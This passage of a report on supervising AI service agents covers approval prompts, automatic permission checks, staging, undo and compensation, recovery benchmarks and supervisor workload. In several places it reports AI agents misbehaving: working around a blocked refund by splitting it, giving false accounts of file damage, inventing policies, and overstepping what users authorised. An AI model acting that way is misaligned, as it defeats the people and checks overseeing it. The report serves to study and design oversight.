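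| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 43 |

For the invoices, the statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked to the relevant log entries, but the person had to compare the effect with the rule. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, and both did equally badly on violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with each prompt.

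People also rejected more safe requests with the better prompts, which would matter more in a shop, where most requests are safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 refunds, 30 are wrong, catching an error saves £75, and rejecting a correct refund costs £20. At the rates in this experiment, moving from the shortest prompt to the fullest would catch about nine more errors, worth £690, but would wrongly reject about 57 more refunds, costing £1,130. The drop in safe approvals could be due to chance, and people who see fewer unsafe requests may become less suspicious. A shop should measure both missed errors and wrongly rejected refunds before it adopts a more detailed prompt.

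The statements in the experiment were also always correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that detects such violations found 89 per cent of them. A supervisor who relies on its statements could be falsely reassured when it misses a violation.

Approval should also cover only the exact action the supervisor saw. Hossain and colleagues have the system check again if any details change after the review. If a supervisor approves a £60 payment to the original card and the agent switches to another card, the system should stop it.

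### Letting software do most of the approving

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most new users of its coding agent to approve each action and made an automatic check the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November the automatic check was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended sessions and those configured for American health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

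Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. The agent can read files and edit files in its own project without being checked. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether the user has authorised the next one. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. A fast filter examines each of these actions first, and a slower review follows only if the filter flags the action.

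When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. This limits how long the agent can keep trying things the user might not want.

The strongest argument for the change is that people were already checking little. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts hadn't made the effect of the command clear.

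Adding an inattentive reviewer to the automatic check would also achieve little. In the tester experiment, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. But this result doesn't show what a careful supervisor with a clear prompt could add.

In tests of the earlier version, the automatic check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could take a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

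A similar default could work for some service actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check's detection rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Ordinary software can enforce clear rules, such as the £50 limit, even more reliably. Supervisors would then have fewer prompts and could review each one properly.

However, two features of the coding check would cause trouble in a shop. It treats the user's messages as the source of permission, but a customer who writes "please refund me in full" can't authorise a refund that breaks the shop's policy. It also ignores what tools return, as a defence against malicious instructions hidden there. A check on refunds would need some of that information, such as the order's price and whether a manager had approved the payment.

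The agent's search for another way forward could also make things worse. If the check blocks a £60 refund, the agent might try two payments of £30. Anthropic tells its agent not to work around a block, but a shop should also have software add up all the refunds on an order. If the agent hands the case back only after three failed attempts, the customer has to wait, perhaps without knowing why. A refund over the limit should go to a manager at the first block, because there is no safer version of the payment for the agent to try.

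A shop could therefore start with automatic checks on changes it can easily reverse, such as ticket labels. It has less reason to copy the default for refunds and customer e-mails, which are harder to undo.

### How hard should it be to say no?

A supervisor who spots a mistake may still let it stand if the effort of fixing it, called override friction, is too great. For example, approving a refund often takes one click, while refusing it may mean finding the faulty step, writing an explanation and dealing with the customer.

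Finding the faulty step can be the most discouraging part of correcting an agent. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues said of having only a final check, "I don't know which step to check." Participants could click to mark the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there. More frequent checks cut diagnosis time by 17 per cent and time spent redoing work by 22 per cent.

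Supervisors should also be able to change an action, not just allow or refuse it. In *DelegationBench*, a person sometimes approved an action with a change, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. Most of the models then did exactly what the person had approved. A refund prompt could similarly let the supervisor correct the amount, with software ensuring that the agent pays the new sum. No experiment has measured how many more mistakes service supervisors would correct if overruling the agent took less effort.

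Effort can also be useful when it slows down approval. Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they accept an AI system's work, for example by having them answer a question or give their own judgment first. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that the most effective versions often frustrated people.

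Cognitive forcing doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, who may most need a prompt to think.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of prompting people to examine AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The 214 participants saw five plans, three of them flawed, along with a draft based on each plan. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

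People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither question clearly beat the "Proceed" button. Doing both was no better than looking for assumptions alone. The questions did not measurably increase overall workload. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although those who answered it did worst, so an organization shouldn't choose between such questions based on which one staff prefer.

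A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict the main one. It ranks the assumptions group lowest in accuracy instead of highest and reverses the order of the other groups. It also shows people as more accurate on flawed work than on sound work, the opposite of the raw results. The two analyses can't both be right as published. The most likely explanation is that the further analysis swapped right and wrong answers, in which case the corrected result would strengthen the case for the assumptions question.

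Even when a forcing question works, it takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 300 approvals, it takes 100 minutes of a supervisor's shift. People may also learn to answer it automatically, as they do with ordinary prompts, and an experiment with five tasks is too short to show whether they do.

A shop could ask such questions only about the few actions that are both costly and hard to undo, and make them specific enough that the supervisor has to look something up. For the kettle refund, "Who approved the amount over £50?" would be more useful than "Are you sure?", because the supervisor can't answer it without finding the approval or noticing that there isn't one. The question should appear only when the supervisor tries to approve the refund, and stopping the refund should still take one click.

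## How are an agent's wrong actions put right?

Some wrong actions get past every check, and someone then has to correct them. How fully they can be corrected depends on the kind of action and how quickly someone notices the mistake.

### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some, such as looking up an order, change nothing and need no repair. Reversible actions have an exact opposite, as when someone deletes a file the agent created. Compensable actions have no exact opposite, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a wrong e-mail. Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only an impractical one. The paper's examples include a settled payment.

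Suppose the agent in the kettle case refunds £60 without asking a manager, e-mails the customer to confirm and closes the ticket. The next morning a manager finds that the shop had already sent a replacement kettle, so it didn't owe the customer a refund.

| Wrong action | Class | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the ticket | Reversible | Reopen it | A satisfaction survey that went out on closure |
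| Refund still being processed | Compensable | Ask the payment company to stop it | A fee |
| Refund already on the customer's card | Irreversible for the shop acting alone | Ask for the money back, or write it off | A loss, or an annoyed customer |
| E-mail confirming the refund | Compensable | Send a correction | The customer has read the first one |

The supervisor should first reopen the ticket, so that colleagues and the customer aren't dealing with a closed case. The supervisor should stop the payment next, because it is the only repair with a deadline. The e-mail should wait until the supervisor knows whether the payment has stopped. Otherwise it might ask the customer to return money that never arrived, and would then need correcting too. The supervisor can close the ticket again after dealing with both the money and the customer.

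A company can do this sorting in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions when the company writes its policy and requiring explicit authorization for those that nobody can compensate for. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before anyone approves an action, so the reviewer can inspect them. A refund prompt could similarly show how long the shop has to stop the payment.

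### Holding changes back

Repair is easiest if the action hasn't taken effect yet. Staging means that software collects an agent's changes and carries them out only after a check. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this to a whole task:

1. While the agent works, its changes to local records go into a separate copy, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox.
2. At the end, software checks all the changes together, along with a record of which information led to which action.
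3. If they pass, the software updates the real records and releases the outbox. If not, it discards the changes and sends nothing.

In the kettle case, the refund, the e-mail and the closure would all still be pending when the software found that no manager had approved the payment. Because the software checks the whole task, it could also detect a problem with two £30 refunds that would each pass if checked separately.

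In tests on 45 tasks where an unprotected agent always broke a rule, Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. An agent in a real shop will also make mistakes that the shop's rules don't cover, and staging can't stop those unless a person notices them before the staged actions take effect.

Staging also has drawbacks in live service, because a customer may be waiting in the chat for an answer and some steps need the real result of an earlier one. For example, the agent can't quote a payment reference before the payment has gone through. Once the outbox releases an action, Cordon can only keep a record to help with compensation.

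### When coding agents damage files

The best evidence on staging and undo comes from programming. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Missing or unclear approval prompts, discussed earlier, were a factor in 105 of the 290.

The following percentages cover the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, and each leaves out unknown cases. The agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases, apologised in 21 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent. People noticed the problem immediately in 83 per cent of cases, but the rate in everyday use is probably lower because people can't report damage they never notice. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent of cases and took substantial effort in 29 per cent. In the other 40 per cent, some or all of the loss was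 permanent.

To reduce such losses, the researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it saves a snapshot of the files and lists what the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

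The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in eight with YoloFS. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for instance when an installer overwrote the project's settings. Those changes were still waiting for the user's review, but a program stood in for the user, so the test can't show whether a person would have rejected them.

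YoloFS also reduced how often Claude Code needed the user, from an average of 0.9 times per task to 0.4 across 112 routine tasks. The success rate was about the same (99 per cent with YoloFS, 98 per cent without).

The agent corrected the eight cases in which the damage conflicted with the request, but not the three in which the damage looked like part of the job. A refund without approval is more like those three, since the customer asked for a refund. A list of changes might therefore help a service agent notice that it had cancelled the wrong order, but not that it had skipped an approval.

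### Why going back can repeat a payment

A snapshot of the shop's records doesn't include the text that serves as the agent's memory. If software restores only the records, the agent may carry on as if the deleted changes still existed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's text and its working environment together, and lets the agent resume with information from the failed attempt.

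Neither kind of snapshot recovers money the shop has already refunded. If the agent returns to a point before the refund and continues, it may issue the refund again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a snapshot can repeat actions outside the system unless the snapshot records which ones have already happened. Software that rolls back the kettle ticket must therefore keep the record of the refund, even if it deletes everything else.

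### Compensating instead of restoring

Database researchers dealt with a similar problem long before language models. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long jobs from locking records that other jobs needed. They split a long job into steps T1, T2 and so on up to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately, and gave each step that might need undoing a compensating step, C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

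- T1, T2, …, Tn, if the job finishes.
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1, if it stops after step j.

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent books a flight and then an airport transfer for it, the transfer should be cancelled first.

Compensating for a step means taking a new action to correct it, not restoring the old records. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a system cancels an airline reservation by subtracting one from the current number of bookings. It can't put back the earlier number because other people may have booked or cancelled seats since then. Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggest compensating for a letter with a second letter that explains the problem, and for a cheque with an order to stop payment. These are much the same repairs as in the kettle case.

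In strict reverse order, the supervisor would correct the e-mail before stopping the refund. That works less well here because the wording of the correction depends on whether the payment stops. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that orders compensations using a record of which steps depend on which. A shop similarly needs to know which of its repairs depend on others.

Sometimes it is better to finish the job than to undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery. Suppose the shop did owe the customer £60, and the agent's only mistake was paying it without approval. Taking the money back and paying it again would help nobody. The supervisor should ask the manager to review the payment now and record that the approval came late. Many false-passes probably need this kind of repair, such as giving a missed notice as soon as possible.

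A compensating step can also fail, and repeating it may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second method ready or handing the problem to a person, which they consider inelegant but practical. If the payment company can't stop the refund, the supervisor has to decide what to do next.

### When a later step has used the wrong result

Suppose the agent wrongly adds £60 of store credit to an account that held £20. The customer spends £50 before anyone notices, which leaves £30. Restoring the old balance of £20 would give the customer £50 of goods for nothing. Subtracting the £60 instead leaves the account at −£30, because the customer has spent £30 of the wrong credit.

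Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compare two ways of handling such cases. The first is to undo everything that used the wrong value, which here would mean cancelling the £50 order, then its delivery, then any stock the shop had ordered to replace it. They call this a cascading abort and warn that it can spread uncontrollably. The second is to compensate for the original mistake, leave the later steps in place and make the records consistent again.

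Putting a wrong action right can require a judgment. In an example from Korth and colleagues, a customer returns goods after the shop has already ordered more from its supplier, and whether to cancel that order depends on the shop's policy. In the store credit example, someone must decide whether to ask the customer for £30 or write it off. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more of these decisions there are likely to be.

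### How often agents recover

Until recently, researchers built ways to undo agents' work without measuring how well agents recovered. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that 27 of 435 works covered rollback and none measured recovery.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the agent's action went through but the confirmation never arrived, which looks to the agent as if the action had failed. Recovery meant finishing the task with nothing missing and nothing done twice. Without the fault, two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of tasks. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. When the agents simply tried again, 53 per cent of runs ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge.

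Newer commercial models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79 per cent of tasks normally, but recovered only about 21 per cent of the time when they simply retried.

In tests with the two commercial models on four technical tasks, such as changing the structure of a database, the right response depended on when the fault occurred.

| When the fault struck | Recovered by retrying | Recovered by checking first |
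|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

All the recoveries in the middle row came from one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see the half-finished change or had no permitted way to repair it.

When a confirmation was lost, the most effective remedy was to change the systems that received the requests. Each request carries a label, and if the same label arrives twice, the receiving system returns the first result instead of acting again. At first, only three of the 12 services supported these labels, and the commercial models recovered 33 per cent of the time. When the researchers added support to the other nine, recovery rose to 97 per cent, with no duplicates. A shop would have to choose the labels carefully. The test built them from the task and the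 details of the request, so two genuine refunds of £30 on one ticket would carry the same label, and the customer would receive only one.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the saga idea on customer service tasks. The RAC software logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. On τ²-bench, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82 per cent of airline tasks, and an agent with RAC succeeded in 97 per cent. In retail tasks, the rates were 90 and 100 per cent. These aren't recovery rates, because an agent could also succeed by handing the case to a person.

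A harder test measured recovery directly by having the agent book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. In three runs each, the ordinary agent never did this and RAC did it twice. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three times. Three runs are far too few to compare the models, but these results give no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

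When RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. This is a weakness in service work, because RAC could roll back a refund but do nothing about the e-mail that promised it. A shop should instead have its software send an action to a supervisor when it finds no way to compensate for it.

Agents may also have to undo work because the customer's wishes change. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for this on simulated travel, event and publishing tasks. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly reversed, then restarts from just before it. An AI judge scored the results at 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 for starting again from scratch. The agent discarded 0.8 steps on average, compared with 11.4 when starting again. Agents that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so asking the customer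 the right question first is still better than repairing the work later.

### Two wrong promises

Customer service has well-documented cases of wrong promises, though the systems involved gave answers rather than changing records. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the tribunal decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page linked from that answer, ruled out claims after travel.

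Moffatt applied within days, and the airline refused. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee acknowledged the wording was misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 voucher but not the fare difference. Moffatt got about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, only after the tribunal ruled in February 2024, 15 months after the chat. Other travellers who got the same answer may never have claimed anything.

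The software company Cursor corrected a similar mistake much faster. In April 2025 its support bot, which signed its e-mails "Sam", told a customer that a subscription covered only one device, though the company had no such rule. Customers shared the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling. One of the founders publicly corrected the reply within hours, and the company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies. The refund and the labels would not necessarily bring back people who had already cancelled.

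Customers discovered both mistakes because the false rules hindered them. They would have had much less reason to report a false rule that favoured them.

### How mistakes affect later reliance

After a mistake, a supervisor also has to decide how much to rely on the agent from then on. One wrong refund among hundreds is weak evidence about the agent's overall accuracy. But if the agent paid £60 because it misread the limit, it has probably made the same mistake on other tickets. The supervisor should search for those and check all refunds near the limit until somebody fixes the cause. The misreading is no reason to check address changes more closely.

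Much of the research on repairing trust concerns robots, whose failures people usually see happen, so its findings may not apply to agents in service work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people became less willing to reassign work to a robot after as few as two errors. An apology helped repair their trust, which lasted among participants aged 25 to 30 but quickly faded among those aged 18 to 24.

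What the system says about its mistake also matters. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier work with robots that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses. It also cites evidence that people trust a robot more if it tries to repair the problem, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, but agreed less about what a chatbot should say after making something up. The study had no version without an apology, so it can't show whether apologising was better than only correcting the error.

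Apologies and other verbal responses help less when the mistakes continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept making mistakes, which may not have left time for trust to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply after a broken promise to improve than after simpler responses. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites a study in which trust rose above its starting level after people were shown that a system had improved.

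Calibrated reliance means restoring trust in an agent only if it has become more reliable. A language model can write a moving apology and make the same mistake on the next ticket. Explanations can also mislead. One study in *When Robots Say No* found that blaming outside causes repaired trust best, so an agent could regain trust by blaming a refund tool even if the tool was not at fault. A supervisor needs to know what caused the error, what has changed since, and how well the agent now handles similar tickets.

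### Does easy undo make people check less?

Checking less can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. In the earlier refund example with a supervisor who catches 60 per cent of errors, suppose a new undo button cuts the cost of an error from £80 to £10 if somebody finds it soon after payment. If people would find about 28 per cent or more of errors that soon without a review, reviewing every refund costs more than it saves.

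Supervisors may check less because they can undo mistakes, and then miss the mistakes they need to undo. People may also overestimate what an undo button covers. In the file-system study, 42 per cent of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involved files or secrets outside the agent's project, where the project's version history would be of little use. Similarly, an undo button for refunds wouldn't retract the e-mails.

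There is no direct evidence that being able to undo an agent's actions makes people careless. Perera, Sah, Zhai and their colleagues all tested software without human supervisors, and so did YoloFS. Research on complacency makes the effect plausible. Programmers' growing use of auto-approval is also consistent with it, since their changes are often easy to reverse, but that trend has several other possible explanations.

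Before giving every supervisor an undo button, a shop could test whether having one makes them miss more errors. It could give the button to half its supervisors, chosen at random, and show both groups made-up refunds that break the policy. If the group with the button caught fewer of them, the shop could compare the cost of the extra missed errors with the savings from easier repairs.

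## What does supervising an agent cost people, and what do they learn?

Checking an agent's work and fixing its mistakes takes effort, but it may also teach the supervisor where the agent goes wrong. Haq and Chiu, who list delegating, monitoring, intervening and recovering as the supervisor's four jobs, include both the effort and the learning in one model. The model starts from three design choices: the agent's autonomy mode, how much of its uncertainty it shows, and how hard it is to override. They predict that these choices jointly affect how well people calibrate their reliance.

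From there the model has two paths: "effort burden", the attention and energy that oversight uses up, and "epistemic growth", what people learn by doing it. The paths work against each other, since a supervisor who reads every trace learns more about the agent but is also more tired by the end of the shift. Together they shape what Haq and Chiu call perceived resilience, or how well people feel they can cope with the agent's errors.

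Haq and Chiu plan to test the model online, with people sorting customer-support tickets. The three design choices have two settings each, which makes eight combinations, and each participant will work with only one. No results have appeared, so the model is still a set of predictions.

### What a joint effect would look like

Suppose the experiment compares an agent that asks for approval with one that acts and reports, and measures how often people make the right decision about a ticket. The figures below are invented.

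| Autonomy mode | Overruling the agent | Doubts hidden | Doubts shown | Gain from showing doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | Easy | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Asks first | Hard | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| Acts and reports | Easy | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Acts and reports | Hard | 55% | 57% | 2 points |

When the agent asks first, showing its doubts adds 5 points whether overruling it is easy or hard. When it acts first, showing its doubts adds 20 points if overruling is easy but only 2 if it is hard, perhaps because people who see a problem then don't bother to fix it. The three-way interaction is how much more easy overruling adds to this gain when the agent acts first than when it asks first, (20 − 2) − (5 − 5) = 18 points. If easy overruling had added 18 points to the gain in both modes, the interaction would have been zero.

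An effect like this takes a very large experiment to detect. The 18-point figure is calculated from the averages of all eight groups, each with its own random error. With equal groups and equally varied scores, its standard error is four times that of the simple difference between showing doubts and hiding them. Detecting a three-way effect therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. A small experiment that found no three-way effect would be only weak evidence that none exists.

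The planned outcome is also a self-report of how well people feel able to cope. Self-reports have been a poor guide to behaviour in other studies of reliance, so it would help to plant some errors and record who corrects them. A single online session can show whether supervising is tiring, but not whether it changes people's skills over months.

### When supervising takes longer than doing the work

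Counting only time, supervision pays when

w + e × t < h

where *h* is the time an employee needs to handle a ticket alone, *w* is the time spent watching or checking the agent, *e* is the share of tickets the employee has to take over, and *t* is the time a takeover takes.

Suppose an employee takes five minutes to process a refund, and has to take over one in five of the agent's tickets, which also takes five minutes. If checking the agent's work takes two minutes, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 minutes per ticket, so the agent saves two minutes. If the supervisor repeats the identity check and looks up the order again, checking takes four and a half minutes and the average rises to 5.5 minutes, which is slower than working without the agent. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms and cockpits, cites an experiment in which computer help also made performance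 worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

The Taobao trial gives the best figures from service work. Supervisors had to take over from the agent in 65 per cent of the 11,069 chats it started. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that an employee had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length compared with an employee alone | Customer rating (1–5) |
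|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear difference |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |

(The published text gives the first saving as 64.6 per cent, but that number is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and works out at 48 per cent. The other lengths needed the same conversion.)

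These figures are conversation lengths, so they measure the customer's time better than the supervisor's. When the software flagged a technical problem, the supervisor handled about two-thirds of the exchanges and the agent had already dealt with the rest, so a chat that took 21 per cent longer may still have been less work for the supervisor.

The matching probably also makes the agent's solo chats look better than they were and the takeovers look worse. Wang and colleagues could match customers on their history and type of problem, but not on whether they would have become upset, and some of the angry customers would have been difficult for anyone.

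Supervisors seem to have tried less hard with customers who had been arguing with the agent. After taking over these chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when they took over because of a technical problem. They also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, though they were just as sympathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that people make less effort when a conversation looks impossible to rescue. The software also flagged these chats late, after the arguing had gone on for some time.

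Bainbridge described a related difficulty with taking over. Operators in the plants she discussed came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who takes over a chat has to read the conversation while a frustrated customer waits.

Supervising did not make the Taobao employees worse at the rest of their job. Chats they handled from start to finish became about 2 per cent quicker, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. But standard chats made up only about 6 per cent of the total. An employee who supervised agents all day would handle fewer chats of their own and take over many more from agents.

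### Is it tiring?

The Taobao data came from logs and transcripts, which can't show how employees felt. The main evidence on that is a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American employees of large companies, which Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) described for managers in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. According to ITPro, people whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than people who did little of it.

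These differences are between people in different jobs, and firms may give agents to staff who already have the most to do. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes one of the consultants as saying that the problem affected people seen as high performers. Fourteen per cent of AI users had experienced "brain fry", but they were asked whether they had *ever* felt mentally fatigued by using, interacting with or overseeing AI too much. The figure could therefore include people who felt this only once, or who felt it from writing prompts rather than supervising an agent.

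Experiments give firmer evidence that particular kinds of oversight take more effort. Editing an agent's plan raised people's workload in the study by He and colleagues, and so did the more detailed approval prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. With the more detailed prompts, people also caught more unsafe requests, as Haq and Chiu's model would predict if better calibration requires more effort. Nobody has measured whether the effort accumulates over a week of supervising service agents.

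### Getting to know the agent

The model's other path depends on people learning from supervision. They might learn about the agent and become more skilled at the work itself, and the evidence on these two kinds of learning is quite different.

People can quickly learn to tell when an AI system is right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was correct over 50 trials. Their accuracy rose from 62 per cent in the first ten trials to 86 per cent in the last ten. In one version, the AI's confidence signals were reversed, with high confidence accompanying wrong answers. Accuracy in that version rose from 42 per cent, worse than guessing, to 69 per cent. Participants could hardly have learned to read the reversed signal without finding out which answers were right.

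Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't find out whether an AI assistant was right. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and people could change their answer after each one. The fifth discussion tested whether the assistant could persuade people when it argued for either a right or a wrong answer.

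When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, four conversations with the assistant that was always wrong did not make people warier of it than of the one that was always right. It still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right. Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when feedback exposed mistakes, so experience mostly removed trust that people had given in advance.

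People got these hard questions right only about half the time, so they had little chance of spotting bad advice on their own. A supervisor who knows the refund policy has a better chance, but customers seldom complain about generous refunds or missed notices. A supervisor who learns only from complaints will get to know the mistakes customers report and may conclude that the others are rare. The shop can correct this with little effort by sending supervisors the audit results for the tickets they let through, including those that turned out to be fine.

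Reliance can also grow with experience for reasons other than learning. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-support workers who received suggested replies from an AI system. Over five months, all groups of workers followed the suggestions more often. The most skilled workers increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although the AI had not made them more productive and their customers had become slightly less satisfied. The researchers suggest that these workers may have relied on the AI too much.

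### Keeping or losing the skill to do the work

The same study has the most encouraging evidence that service workers can gain skill from using an AI system. The system sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and the workers had to carry on without it. Those who had used it for about a month were hardly faster during a failure than before they got it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Only workers who had closely followed the system's suggestions showed this gain, so they seem to have learned by trying the suggestions out.

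The estimates are noisy. Workers even appeared to save more time during failures than when the AI was working, so the chats in those hours were probably unusual. The estimates also measure speed, not correctness. More importantly, this AI only advised. The workers read each suggestion, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer replied. If an agent handles the whole conversation, the supervisor gets none of that practice unless something goes wrong.

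Studies of people who let AI do the thinking are less encouraging. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it (*When AI performs, what remains?*, 2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that developers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less, while those who used it to help them understand kept more of what they learned. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have differed from the others from the start.

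The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes that had the opposite result. Access to an AI assistant raised 211 people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

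*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, mostly with fraction problems. Participants worked for ten to fifteen minutes with or without an AI that already had the solutions, and then everyone did three problems alone. In the first trial, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and the others solved 74 per cent. That gap overstates the effect, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the AI had helped some weak participants pass. With a fairer screening test, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

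People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, but they may have lost the will to try, because the AI was removed without warning and wrong answers carried no penalty. In the second trial, the drop was concentrated in the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent among those who asked for hints. This is evidence about effort right after handing work over. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) applies the same caution to short experiments in general, though it also cites a study lasting several weeks in which people's accuracy on new items, tested straight after they used AI, declined.

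People may also remember less of the work they do with AI, and this loss may matter more to a supervisor who has to repair something. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. Two days later, 41 per cent of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others. When a customer writes back about a refund, an employee who handled it personally will probably remember something about it, while one who only approved it may have to start from the agent's trace.

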